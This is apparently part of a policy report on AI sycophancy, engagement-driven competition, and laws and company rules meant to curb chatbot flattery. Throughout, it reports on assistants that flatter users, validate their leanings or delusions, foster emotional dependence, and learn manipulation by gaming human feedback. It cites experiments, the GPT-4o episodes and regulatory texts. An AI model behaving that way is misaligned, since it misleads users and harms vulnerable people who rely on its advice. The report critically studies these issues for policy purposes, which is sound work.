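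Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no demand for extra flattery. About 1,500 people each made ten economic decisions, such as investing money, giving to a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Before most of the decisions, they talked with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Half the time, its system prompt included an extra sentence telling it to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. With that sentence, 77% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 62% without it.

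After each chat, people said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, knowing that the choice would take effect for a few of them. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic version again, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. They also rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable. Which model they had used mattered more, as people were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

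The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so these people may have had as much flattery as they wanted. What people want probably also depends on the subject. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, while someone describing a fight with a friend may mostly want support. In the same experiment, people were more likely to ask for AI help with decisions that had a correct answer and less likely to do so with moral decisions.

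Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model favored the user's leaning on average, but sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. If competition strongly rewarded more flattery, newer models should have been clearly more sycophantic. But the test covered only first answers about economic decisions, so it could have missed a rise in personal conversations.

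### Whether people keep using what they prefer

People may say they prefer an assistant after one conversation and still stop using it a month later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how the appeal of "relationship-seeking" AI changes over time. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions expressed emotions, talked about themselves and showed personal interest in the user. Relationship-seeking differs from sycophancy because a model can be warm and still disagree with the user.

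In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most popular, and the strongest version put people off. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed.

However, relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment that grew over the month. People who had used these versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship. Across the whole study, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

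An early rating may therefore overstate how much people will enjoy a product later without overstating how much they will use it, and market selection depends on use. In a separate test of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was not far below the level participants liked best. This is consistent with competition pushing assistants toward a popular level of warmth, though companies may also have had other reasons for the change.

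Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring how long people stay with a sycophantic assistant. They assigned most of the 1,364 participants in a three-week study to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. About 16% of those assigned to an AI dropped out, with no significant difference between the three versions. But participants could earn a $10 bonus for finishing, so they had a reason to stay that ordinary users don't.

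Participants in every group still preferred to ask close friends and family for advice rather than the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, although they spent just as much time with other people. If this pattern lasts, people could turn to sycophantic assistants more often instead of friends, as well as instead of competing assistants.

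The most direct evidence about return visits is still OpenAI's test of HH, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o that people came back to more often. But HH differed from other versions in many ways besides flattery. A better study would randomly assign unpaid users to versions that differ only in sycophancy and check who still uses each one months later. Detecting a difference between 92% and 90% retention after one month would take about 3,200 people per version, which is easy for a large AI company but more than most academic studies can recruit.

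### What happened after ChatGPT became less validating

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. According to To Vima, OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o entirely but quickly restored it for paying subscribers because of strong backlash.

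By mid-October, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company was letting customers choose personalities such as "candid," "quirky" or "friendly." That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange." Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

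Code Orange shows that market pressure affected a company's goals, but the investigation gives no data on how many people left ChatGPT or why. Turley may have blamed GPT-5's manner for losses that had other causes, such as better products from competitors.

In December, Altman declared a "code red," which Search Engine Journal describes as a higher priority than code orange. Google's Gemini 3, released the month before, had outperformed ChatGPT on several benchmarks. In his memo, Altman asked for better personalization, faster and more reliable responses, and answers to a wider range of questions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds that he told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents.

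Competition can improve a product by making it faster and more reliable, which helps users without flattering them. But Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman also asked for better use of user signals, the kind of data behind local user preference optimization. Competition can therefore push a company back toward training on user approval, and give it a reason to resist a ban on such training that its rivals don't have to follow.

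In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13 because only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision, including one that demanded the retirement of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, instead.

The 0.1% figure understates demand for a sycophantic model. GPT-4o was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of users paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Newer models also let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm, so some former GPT-4o users may have found enough of what they liked in those models.

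OpenAI had reasons besides low use for retiring GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by To Vima, that the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had also recently combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users, and at least one killing by a user. OpenAI withdrew the model even though staff had credited it with large increases in daily users. Legal risk and concern about harm can evidently outweigh users' preferences, at least after most users have moved to another model.

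### When markets punish flattery

OpenAI withdrew HH in April 2025 because of public ridicule. Ridicule can be a strong deterrent because it can damage a company's reputation before many customers leave. But the milder GG stayed in place, so complaints may limit how sycophantic an assistant becomes without making it honest.

Business customers may restrain engagement pressure more steadily than consumers do. A firm that buys an assistant for accounting or programming loses money when the assistant makes mistakes, and its managers gain nothing when it flatters their employees. Competition for these customers should therefore reward accuracy. It could also improve the consumer product if the business and consumer versions run on the same model, but the developer can still use a system prompt that makes the consumer version more flattering. Employees may also influence which assistant their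 employer buys, and they may like flattery as much as other users do.

High engagement doesn't guarantee a profit. Companion chatbot services, such as Replika and Character.AI, have together attracted hundreds of millions of users, according to Kirk and colleagues. But a service earns money from its users only if they pay or advertisers pay to reach them, and people who talk for hours cost more to serve.

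Companion services also compete with general-purpose assistants. In a survey by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those users, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products designed for companionship.

### Economic models of competition

Economists have a more general reason to hope that competition helps users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, modeled a user who gets advice from several AI providers, none of which fully shares her goals. Their main condition is that some weighted sum of the providers' goals comes close to the user's:

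user's benefit ≈ w₁ × provider 1's benefit + … + wₖ × provider k's benefit + a constant,

where no weight is negative. For example, a doctor might consult assistants built by different drug companies. Each assistant wants patients to get good treatment but also favors its own company's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out in the average.

Collina and colleagues proved that, under this condition, competition can serve the user about as well as a single assistant that fully shared her goals. In the version closest to a consumer market, the user tries every assistant, works out which benefits her most and then uses only that one. They assume that each provider chooses its best strategy given what the others do.

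The condition may fail for engagement. If every provider wants people to use its assistant more than is good for them, the biases all point in the same direction, and no set of positive weights can cancel them. The guarantee no longer applies in that case, although competition might still help. The model also assumes that the user can tell which assistant benefits her most, but many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook flattery for objectivity.

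*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. If providers can treat each user differently, a weak form of the condition is enough to protect every user, but if they have to treat everyone alike, competition can leave all users with almost no useful information. The benefit of personalization seems to conflict with the finding that user profiles make assistants more sycophantic, but users in the model know what is good for them, so providers compete by being useful. Personalization could have the opposite effect if users reward whichever assistant feels most supportive.

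These models don't deal with sycophancy directly. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) notes that economic ideas such as market dominance and competitive entry remain largely unexplored for AI agents. It proposes simulating markets in which users adapt to the assistants they try, and tracking retention and market share. Such simulations will need data on why real people switch assistants, which none of the experiments above collected.

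The number of competing companies could affect whether any of them offers a neutral assistant. Suppose that 55% of people prefer a flattering assistant and 45% a neutral one, roughly the split that Ibrahim and colleagues found if the neutral and challenging versions are counted together. Suppose also that people choose on this trait alone and that companies with the same style split their customers equally. With two companies, both will flatter, because a company that switched to neutral would have 45% of the market instead of 50%. With three, one company does best by staying neutral, because it gets 45% of the market while the two flattering companies get 27.5% each.

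In this example, a third company gives people who dislike flattery an alternative, but most people still choose an assistant that flatters them. A single company could also serve both groups by offering a choice of personalities, as OpenAI now does. Competition would then give more people the assistant they prefer, whether or not it gives good advice.

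## What current laws and company policies restrict

Companies that compete for users have little reason to limit a trait users like unless a rule requires it. Several governments adopted such rules in 2025 and 2026, mostly for companion chatbots and mostly to protect minors. None of the laws described here contains either the narrow or the wide ban on training.

A legislature can regulate the data and scores that train a model, a feature such as memory, the answers a chatbot gives, or the effect on its users. A rule about answers covers flattery whether it comes from ratings, paid labelers or a system prompt, so it applies where both bans do not. But it still lets a company test which version of the chatbot brings people back, and someone has to recognize the flattery to enforce it.

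### Rules about what a chatbot says

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill with unusually strict wording. Under the text in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), companies could have offered children a companion chatbot only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs, preferences, or desires over factual accuracy". The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, and harmed children could have sued.

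Researchers have found some sycophancy in nearly every assistant they have tested, so few could have met that standard. Newsom wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, Newsday reported. In a letter asking for the veto, an industry coalition led by CCIA (2025) also objected that the bill's definitions were vague and its standards for what a company should know were unreasonable. Other critics, described in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), said the bill would have companies and regulators decide what is factual. The clause was somewhat narrower than those critics suggested, because a chatbot can get a fact wrong without putting validation ahead of accuracy. But a court would still have needed to know the facts to decide whether a chatbot had done so.

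New York has since gone further than any other state. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bars companies from giving minors features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" at any point in a conversation. It also bars chatbots from presenting personal opinions, making emotional appeals or claiming a relationship with the minor. The law takes effect January 1, 2027.

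The law covers generative AI that people can write or talk to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. This definition reaches well beyond products sold as companions, as Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) points out. The law exempts customer service, research and technical tools only if they can't discuss anything else, and it exempts systems businesses use internally. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its comments on an earlier draft, the Business Council of New York State objected that the definition was broad enough to cover tutoring programs and coding assistants, which it said don't pose the dangers of companion apps.

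New York's legislators did not define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" in an Associated Press story that Boston 25 News ran as *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. For example, a tutor might truthfully tell a student that she set up an equation correctly before pointing out her mistake. Existing tests for sycophancy may not resolve such cases, because Isley and colleagues found that several common measures scored warmer replies as more sycophantic even when the verdict stayed the same.

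The possible penalty is just as uncertain, because the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation but the law doesn't specify what counts as one violation. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 minors in New York 10 answers each per day, and one answer in 1,000 is flattering. The maximum penalty would be $25 million a day if a court counted each of the 1,000 flattering answers as a violation, but $25,000 in total if it treated the chatbot's tendency to flatter as a single violation.

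Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta, said the law's vague language may violate the First Amendment (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. A ban on flattery or opinions does this if a chatbot's answers are speech, which is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A state could also argue that it is regulating the design of a product for children.

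Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses narrower wording. It requires companies to tell users of any age that a companion chatbot isn't human, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. Its rules on engagement protect only users whom a company knows to be minors and users of chatbots directed at minors. For them, the company must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that create or prolong an emotional relationship. These include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", prompting a minor to come back for companionship, and acting hurt when a minor wants to leave. A violation counts as an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection act, which lets both the attorney general and private citizens sue. Hunton's *Washington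 State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* highlights the private right to sue.

If a chatbot became flattering through selection, the company's lawyers could argue that the word "designed" doesn't apply to the praise, because the company only released the version that did best with users. That defense would be weaker if staff had noticed the praise before the release, as OpenAI's Model Behavior team did in April 2025.

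California addressed the subject again in September 2026 with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with anyone under 18. Proportionate praise is therefore legal, and a company that has taken reasonable measures isn't liable for every lapse. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations, including failures to prevent this kind of flattery, can also sue.

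Neither Washington's law nor SB 1119 clearly covers a chatbot that calmly agrees with a false belief, which is sycophancy even when it involves no praise. "Sycophancy," one of the two terms in New York's law, is probably broad enough to cover this behavior.

### Rules about memory, time and reminders

California's earlier law, SB 243, which Newsom signed on the day he vetoed AB 1064, deals mainly with disclosure and crises. Under LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), companies must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. They must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law has no rule about flattery, training or the choice of a model.

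California legislators had considered a stricter version of SB 243. An automated summary in BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) describes a requirement to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement, but the enacted text doesn't contain it. According to Built In, some safety advocates withdrew their support because of changes made during negotiations.

SB 1119 replaces SB 243's rules for minors with stricter ones, most of which take effect on July 1, 2027. By default, a companion chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation into another, send push notifications, or talk with a child for more than one hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, the law makes some exceptions for saved conversations and for memory with strong safeguards.

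The time limits restrict engagement directly, whatever caused it. If a child can't use a chatbot for more than two hours a day, a company gains nothing from a version that would have kept the child there for three. But a more flattering version could still bring children back on more days, or lead those well below the limit to use it longer.

New York's limit on memory is broader in one respect, because parents can't switch it off. A chatbot can't use what a minor revealed about health, well-being or other personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should reduce the sycophancy that user profiles can cause, but it might also prevent a tutoring chatbot from remembering that a student has dyslexia. California's definition of memory excludes information needed for safety or for a user's preferences, so it may avoid this problem.

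The states also differ in how they decide who is a minor, which affects adults. Washington's rules on engagement apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor or directs its chatbot at minors, so a company with a general audience has a reason not to ask users their age. California lets companies either determine users' ages or give most of the children's protections to everyone. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports that New York's restrictions apply until a company has confirmed that a user is an adult, and that clicking a box that says "I'm over 18" isn't enough.

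An adult in New York who refuses an age check should therefore get the less flattering version, with less memory. Some adults might benefit from that, but others will have to give up privacy to keep features they want. The law requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It also generally requires them to delete the information immediately after the check.

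### Rules about purpose and effect

China's rules protect adults as well as minors. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, effective July 15. The measures cover services that provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and scientific research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

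*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reports that a clause in China's new rules on humanlike AI services prohibits catering to users excessively, or inducing emotional dependence or addiction, in ways that harm their real relationships. On this reading, a regulator would have to show that flattery harmed a user's relationships. ABC Color's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA que imitan personalidad* (2026) instead lists excessive eagerness to please as a separate offense, which would make the rule much stricter.

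China also bars companies from making addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of their service, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). This rule comes closer than the American state laws to restricting engagement pressure itself, because a company that chose models for the dependence they caused would seem to be pursuing a forbidden goal. But a company that chose models because users came back more often could argue that its goal was a useful product.

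The service must also remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and it can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives the usual fine as 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) for serious harm to life or health. That is trivial for a large company, but regulators can also stop a service from registering users or shut it down. Shortly before the rules took effect, the Chinese AI apps Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced they were suspending their AI agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). ABC Color says the rules led Doubao and Qwen to close these features, which let users customize the agents' conversational style.

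Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, protects people of all ages. It prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause prohibits exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. National authorities enforce the article and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

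Article 5 of the EU AI Act can apply whether distorting someone's behavior is the objective of a technique or only its effect. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recognize that a system can learn to manipulate people by gaming human feedback, even if its developer didn't intend this. But ordinary flattery would rarely meet all of the article's conditions. A chatbot that talked someone into stopping essential medication might qualify, while one that only got people to open the app more often probably would not.

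Older consumer protection laws can also apply to how AI products affect users. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI under such laws, saying that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. These suits don't depend on a new rule about flattery, though the states will have to prove their claims about a product whose behavior changed with each update.

### How far the laws reach into development

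A rule about a chatbot's outputs also limits every earlier step to some extent, because a company must avoid building or choosing a chatbot that breaks the rule. The table lists only more direct limits.

| Rule | Training | Choice of release | Prompts and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Courts can order the destruction of some algorithms | None | Limits use of older personal details |
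| Washington HB 2225 | None | None | None |
| California SB 243 | None | None | None |
| California SB 1119 | May limit use of children's data | Requires a risk assessment | Turns off memory by default |
| China's interim measures | Bar dependence as a goal | Bar dependence as a goal | Bar dependence as a goal |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None | Bars release of systems that meet its test | Bars uses that meet its test |

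SB 1119 comes closest to banning training on user data, although the relevant clause was written to protect privacy. A company can use a child's personal information from a chatbot only as necessary to provide or maintain the service the child requested, keep it safe, or comply with the law. The clause may forbid training the next model on a child's ratings if that isn't necessary to maintain the current service. But California's privacy law doesn't treat properly anonymized data as personal information, so a company might anonymize the ratings and still train on them.

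In New York, a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, so a company could lose an entire model. The law doesn't prohibit collecting thumbs-up ratings, so this provision wouldn't apply to a model that learned flattery from lawfully collected ratings.

AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots capable of "optimizing engagement in a manner that supersedes" the safety guardrails the bill listed, one of which concerned validation. New York's law uses similar words but omits the list, so its clause refers only to the chatbot's own safety guardrails. The clause also applies to individual outputs, whereas optimization usually happens over many outputs, in training or in an A/B test. Under New York's law, a company could therefore keep choosing models by how often users return, provided that the models' answers didn't override its safeguards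 or break another part of the law. SB 1119 has no clause about optimizing engagement.

SB 1119 requires a risk assessment before a company offers children a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. A substantial modification is any update that materially changes how the product functions or performs, which could include a new system prompt. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have qualified. OpenAI would have had to evaluate the risk of severe psychological harm to children and reduce any risks it found. Among the versions that passed the assessment, it could still have chosen the one users returned to most. The law also doesn't name sycophancy among the harms a company must evaluate.

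OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded when a reporter asked about New York's law, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026).

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In an August 2025 post titled *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also wrote that it paid attention to whether people returned each day, week or month, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

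But return visits also made HH look good in April 2025. OpenAI could therefore keep its word about time spent and still choose the model that brought people back most often. Its later goal of more daily users didn't contradict the post.

When OpenAI announced plans to show ads in January 2026, it repeated that it did not optimize for time spent and promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its policy on time spent matters more once it sells ads, because longer use creates more chances to show them. Outsiders can look for signs of advertisers' influence by comparing answers to the same questions with and without ads, but they can't check what OpenAI optimizes for unless they see its test results and the reasons for its release decisions.

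Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for model behavior, models should not flatter people or always agree with them. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anyone can test a model against these rules by talking to it, but the rules don't cover how OpenAI should choose a model. The rule against sycophancy was already in the Model Spec in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released HH.

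Anthropic's constitution, a document it uses in training to shape Claude's character, has a similar aim. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to be sycophantic and not to try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only because the conversations are good for them, as they would return to a trusted friend. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn programming.

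Anthropic's constitution for Claude affects training more directly than a law about outputs, because the company uses it to create and grade training examples. But it doesn't forbid Anthropic from training on user ratings or comparing versions by how often people return. Researchers can test whether Claude flatters people, and Anthropic has published evidence about its users' ratings, but outsiders can't see how the company weighs those ratings when it decides what to release. Its February 2026 promise to keep ads out of Claude is easier to check, because users would see any ads.

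A company's promise not to optimize for time spent still has some force, because American regulators can sue companies that deceive consumers. Lawsuits can also reveal internal messages and test results. In California, SB 1119 will require large companies that offer companion chatbots to children to have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years afterward. The auditors will have access to the documents they need to check compliance with the law, but the law does not cover such promises. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

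## Whether rules on training can limit selection at deployment

A company that obeys a ban on training with user data can still choose models, prompts and answers based on how much users like them. Whether the ban is worth having depends on how much those choices can restore the influence that training on user data had, and two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about this.

### The substitution argument

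The pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. A company's revenue depends on how much people use its assistant.
2. Many signals help to predict use, including ratings, return visits, public votes and labelers' guesses about what users enjoy.
3. A company that loses one signal will turn to the next best.
4. The next best signal favors much the same behavior.

Therefore, a ban on one signal changes how an assistant becomes sycophantic but not how sycophantic it becomes.

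Usage influences decisions about consumer assistants, as OpenAI's Code Orange showed in October 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* reports that around the same time, the company announced it would relax some safety restrictions and let the chatbot have more "personality".

None of the laws described above takes a signal away from companies, so it is harder to show that companies switch to another signal after losing one. The closest case is Meta, which stopped using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward, relied mainly on annotators' judgments and still raised engagement.

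The weakest premise is that different signals favor the same behavior. In Chai Research's app, the signal that lengthened conversations most wasn't the one that brought the most people back a month later.

Assistants also aren't becoming more sycophantic in every respect. For *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent the same scripted conversations to 60 models from 13 developers. In them, a user insists, begs, flatters or grieves to get the model to give up a correct fact, write something it should refuse or cheer on a costly plan. Newer models gave in less often, as did models that scored higher on a public index of capability (correlations of −0.64 to −0.69). If competition for users always made assistants more sycophantic, newer models should have given in more. But developers may have fixed this kind of sycophancy because it is easy to notice, and left milder kinds alone.

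### The capacity argument

The more hopeful argument starts from the amount of information each route can carry.

1. The more a company can learn about users' tastes through a route, and the faster it can act on what it learns, the more closely its assistant can follow those tastes.
2. Training on user data carries far more information than the routes a ban leaves open.
3. A model needs a lot of information to learn which users reward flattery.

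A ban on training with user ratings therefore makes assistants less sycophantic, even if companies use every method of increasing engagement that it still allows. It also makes assistants much less able to single out susceptible people.

This argument is convincing for release decisions, because they carry too little information to teach a model the targeted flattery that Williams and colleagues produced by training.

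The capacity argument is much less convincing for methods that tailor the product to each user. A program that picks a prompt for each user, or picks among several answers to each message, can use as many reactions as training does. A company can also change a system prompt overnight. The argument therefore supports a ban much more strongly if the ban also covers rerankers, routers and prompts chosen for individuals.

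A company also needs very little information to make its model flatter everybody a little more, since one bit is enough to pick the warmer of two models. How much such choices can increase flattery depends on how much the candidates differ, which none of the companies above has published. Suppose training on ratings had raised the share of flattering answers from 10% to 30%. The company stops, the share falls back to 10%, and for each of the next five releases the company picks users' favorite from eight candidates. Assume again a correlation of 0.5 between user score and sycophancy. If the candidates' shares of flattering answers have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the five choices raise the share to about 14%. If the standard deviation is five points, they raise it to about 28%, almost as high as when the company trained on ratings.

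### Evidence that would decide between them

A company could test both arguments by developing two series of models side by side. Only one team would be allowed to train on user data, but both could use labelers, user tests and prompts however they liked. After each release, outsiders would measure sycophancy toward simulated users who reward flattery and toward those who don't.

If substitution is nearly complete, the difference between the two series should shrink with each release. If capacity matters more, the difference should last, and only the models trained on user data should learn to treat the two kinds of user differently. Each argument could also be right about part of the problem, in which case general flattery should return after a few releases while targeted flattery stays rare.

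A company's spending would give an earlier hint. If it responded to a ban by running many more user tests, or by hiring labelers to judge what users enjoy, it would be substituting these methods for the banned training, even if its models had not changed yet.

### What happened when Facebook deleted gender

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in work on discrimination. Deleting gender from a program's data to stop it from treating women differently is called fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this fails because other data, which it calls proxies, can still reveal gender, such as the name on a résumé or a person's browsing history.

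Facebook provided a large real-world test. In March 2019, to settle a lawsuit over housing ads, it agreed to change a tool that finds people similar to those on an advertiser's list. For housing, job and credit ads, the new version ignored age, gender, zip code and several other details. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gave both versions lists of voters and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences. When everyone on the list was a woman, the old tool's audience was 96.1% women and the new tool's was 91.2%. The researchers didn't think Facebook had broken its agreement, since it had removed the details it promised to remove. The remaining data was enough for the tool to pick an audience made up mostly of women.

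Deleting more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) reports experiments in which removing gender and race from a program's data did not make its decisions fairer. Also removing the features most closely correlated with gender and race still left some discrimination and made the program less accurate. Moving from the narrow ban to the wide one is a similar step and might have similarly mixed results.

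*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) proves that leaving out a proxy, such as a name, prevents discrimination through it if the proxy has no causal influence on the features the program still uses. For an assistant, the same condition would require that users' approval not influence anything else that goes into the product. Companies that run user tests are far from meeting it.

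The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, though. Facebook deleted gender from the information its tool could use but still had the tool match the advertiser's list, which was all women. A ban on training with ratings removes the goal, because the company no longer trains its model to please users. The tool could also use many details about each person, whereas a release decision conveys a few bits of information. Facebook's experience is a better guide to what happens when a company replaces ratings with a close substitute, such as return visits, or reranks answers by predicted behavior.

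Facebook's parent company, Meta, later accepted a limit on results. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, the people who saw a housing ad had to resemble the people eligible to see it. The mismatch had to be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of ads and for estimated race in 81% of ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without Meta's new system. They estimated that the racial mismatch was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The limit applied to ad delivery, not to the tool that Sapiezynski and colleagues had tested, but it changed the outcome far more than deleting data had.

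### What happened when social media platforms changed their signals

Social media companies have experience with replacing one signal by another. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarized a workshop with staff from seven major platforms and outside researchers. They distinguished four places where a platform can pursue a goal:

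- the formula that ranks posts
- the tests, usually one or two weeks long, that decide whether to launch a change
- the comparisons over 6 to 12 months with users who didn't get a team's changes
- the goals of a team or the whole company

A ban on training signals, like a rule about the ranking formula, leaves the company free to launch whatever brings people back and to reward its staff for doing so.

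Platforms have often changed their ranking formulas while keeping engagement as the goal. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back over time. When YouTube later ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

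This supports the idea that companies drop a signal when another serves the same goal better. But the new signal didn't restore the old behavior, since people saw fewer tabloid videos. If flattery resembles clickbait, a ban on training with quick ratings could push companies toward signals that are better for users and even increase long-term use. We don't know whether it does, because nobody has published a months-long test of versions of a model that differ only in sycophancy.

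Feeds also differ from assistants. A platform can give a post one quality score for all viewers, but whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user said and whether the user was right. Engineers can undo a change to a ranking formula immediately, but a model keeps what it has learned until someone retrains or replaces it. The platforms chose these changes themselves, so their experience is weak evidence of how a company would respond to losing a signal it wanted to keep.

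### Keeping engagement data out of release decisions

Regulators could forbid managers from considering ratings, return visits or time spent when choosing which model to release. The ban would cover A/B tests, leaderboard votes and reward models that predict users' reactions. It would cover system prompts only if a new prompt counted as a release.

To check compliance, an auditor would have to see everything the managers saw, including dashboards and messages. Evasion would still be easy. A company could describe return visits as evidence of usefulness, as OpenAI has done, or use engagement data to choose training recipes long before a release decision. If a team's yearly goal is still to increase daily users, its managers will tend to favor the version they expect to do that, even without seeing test results.

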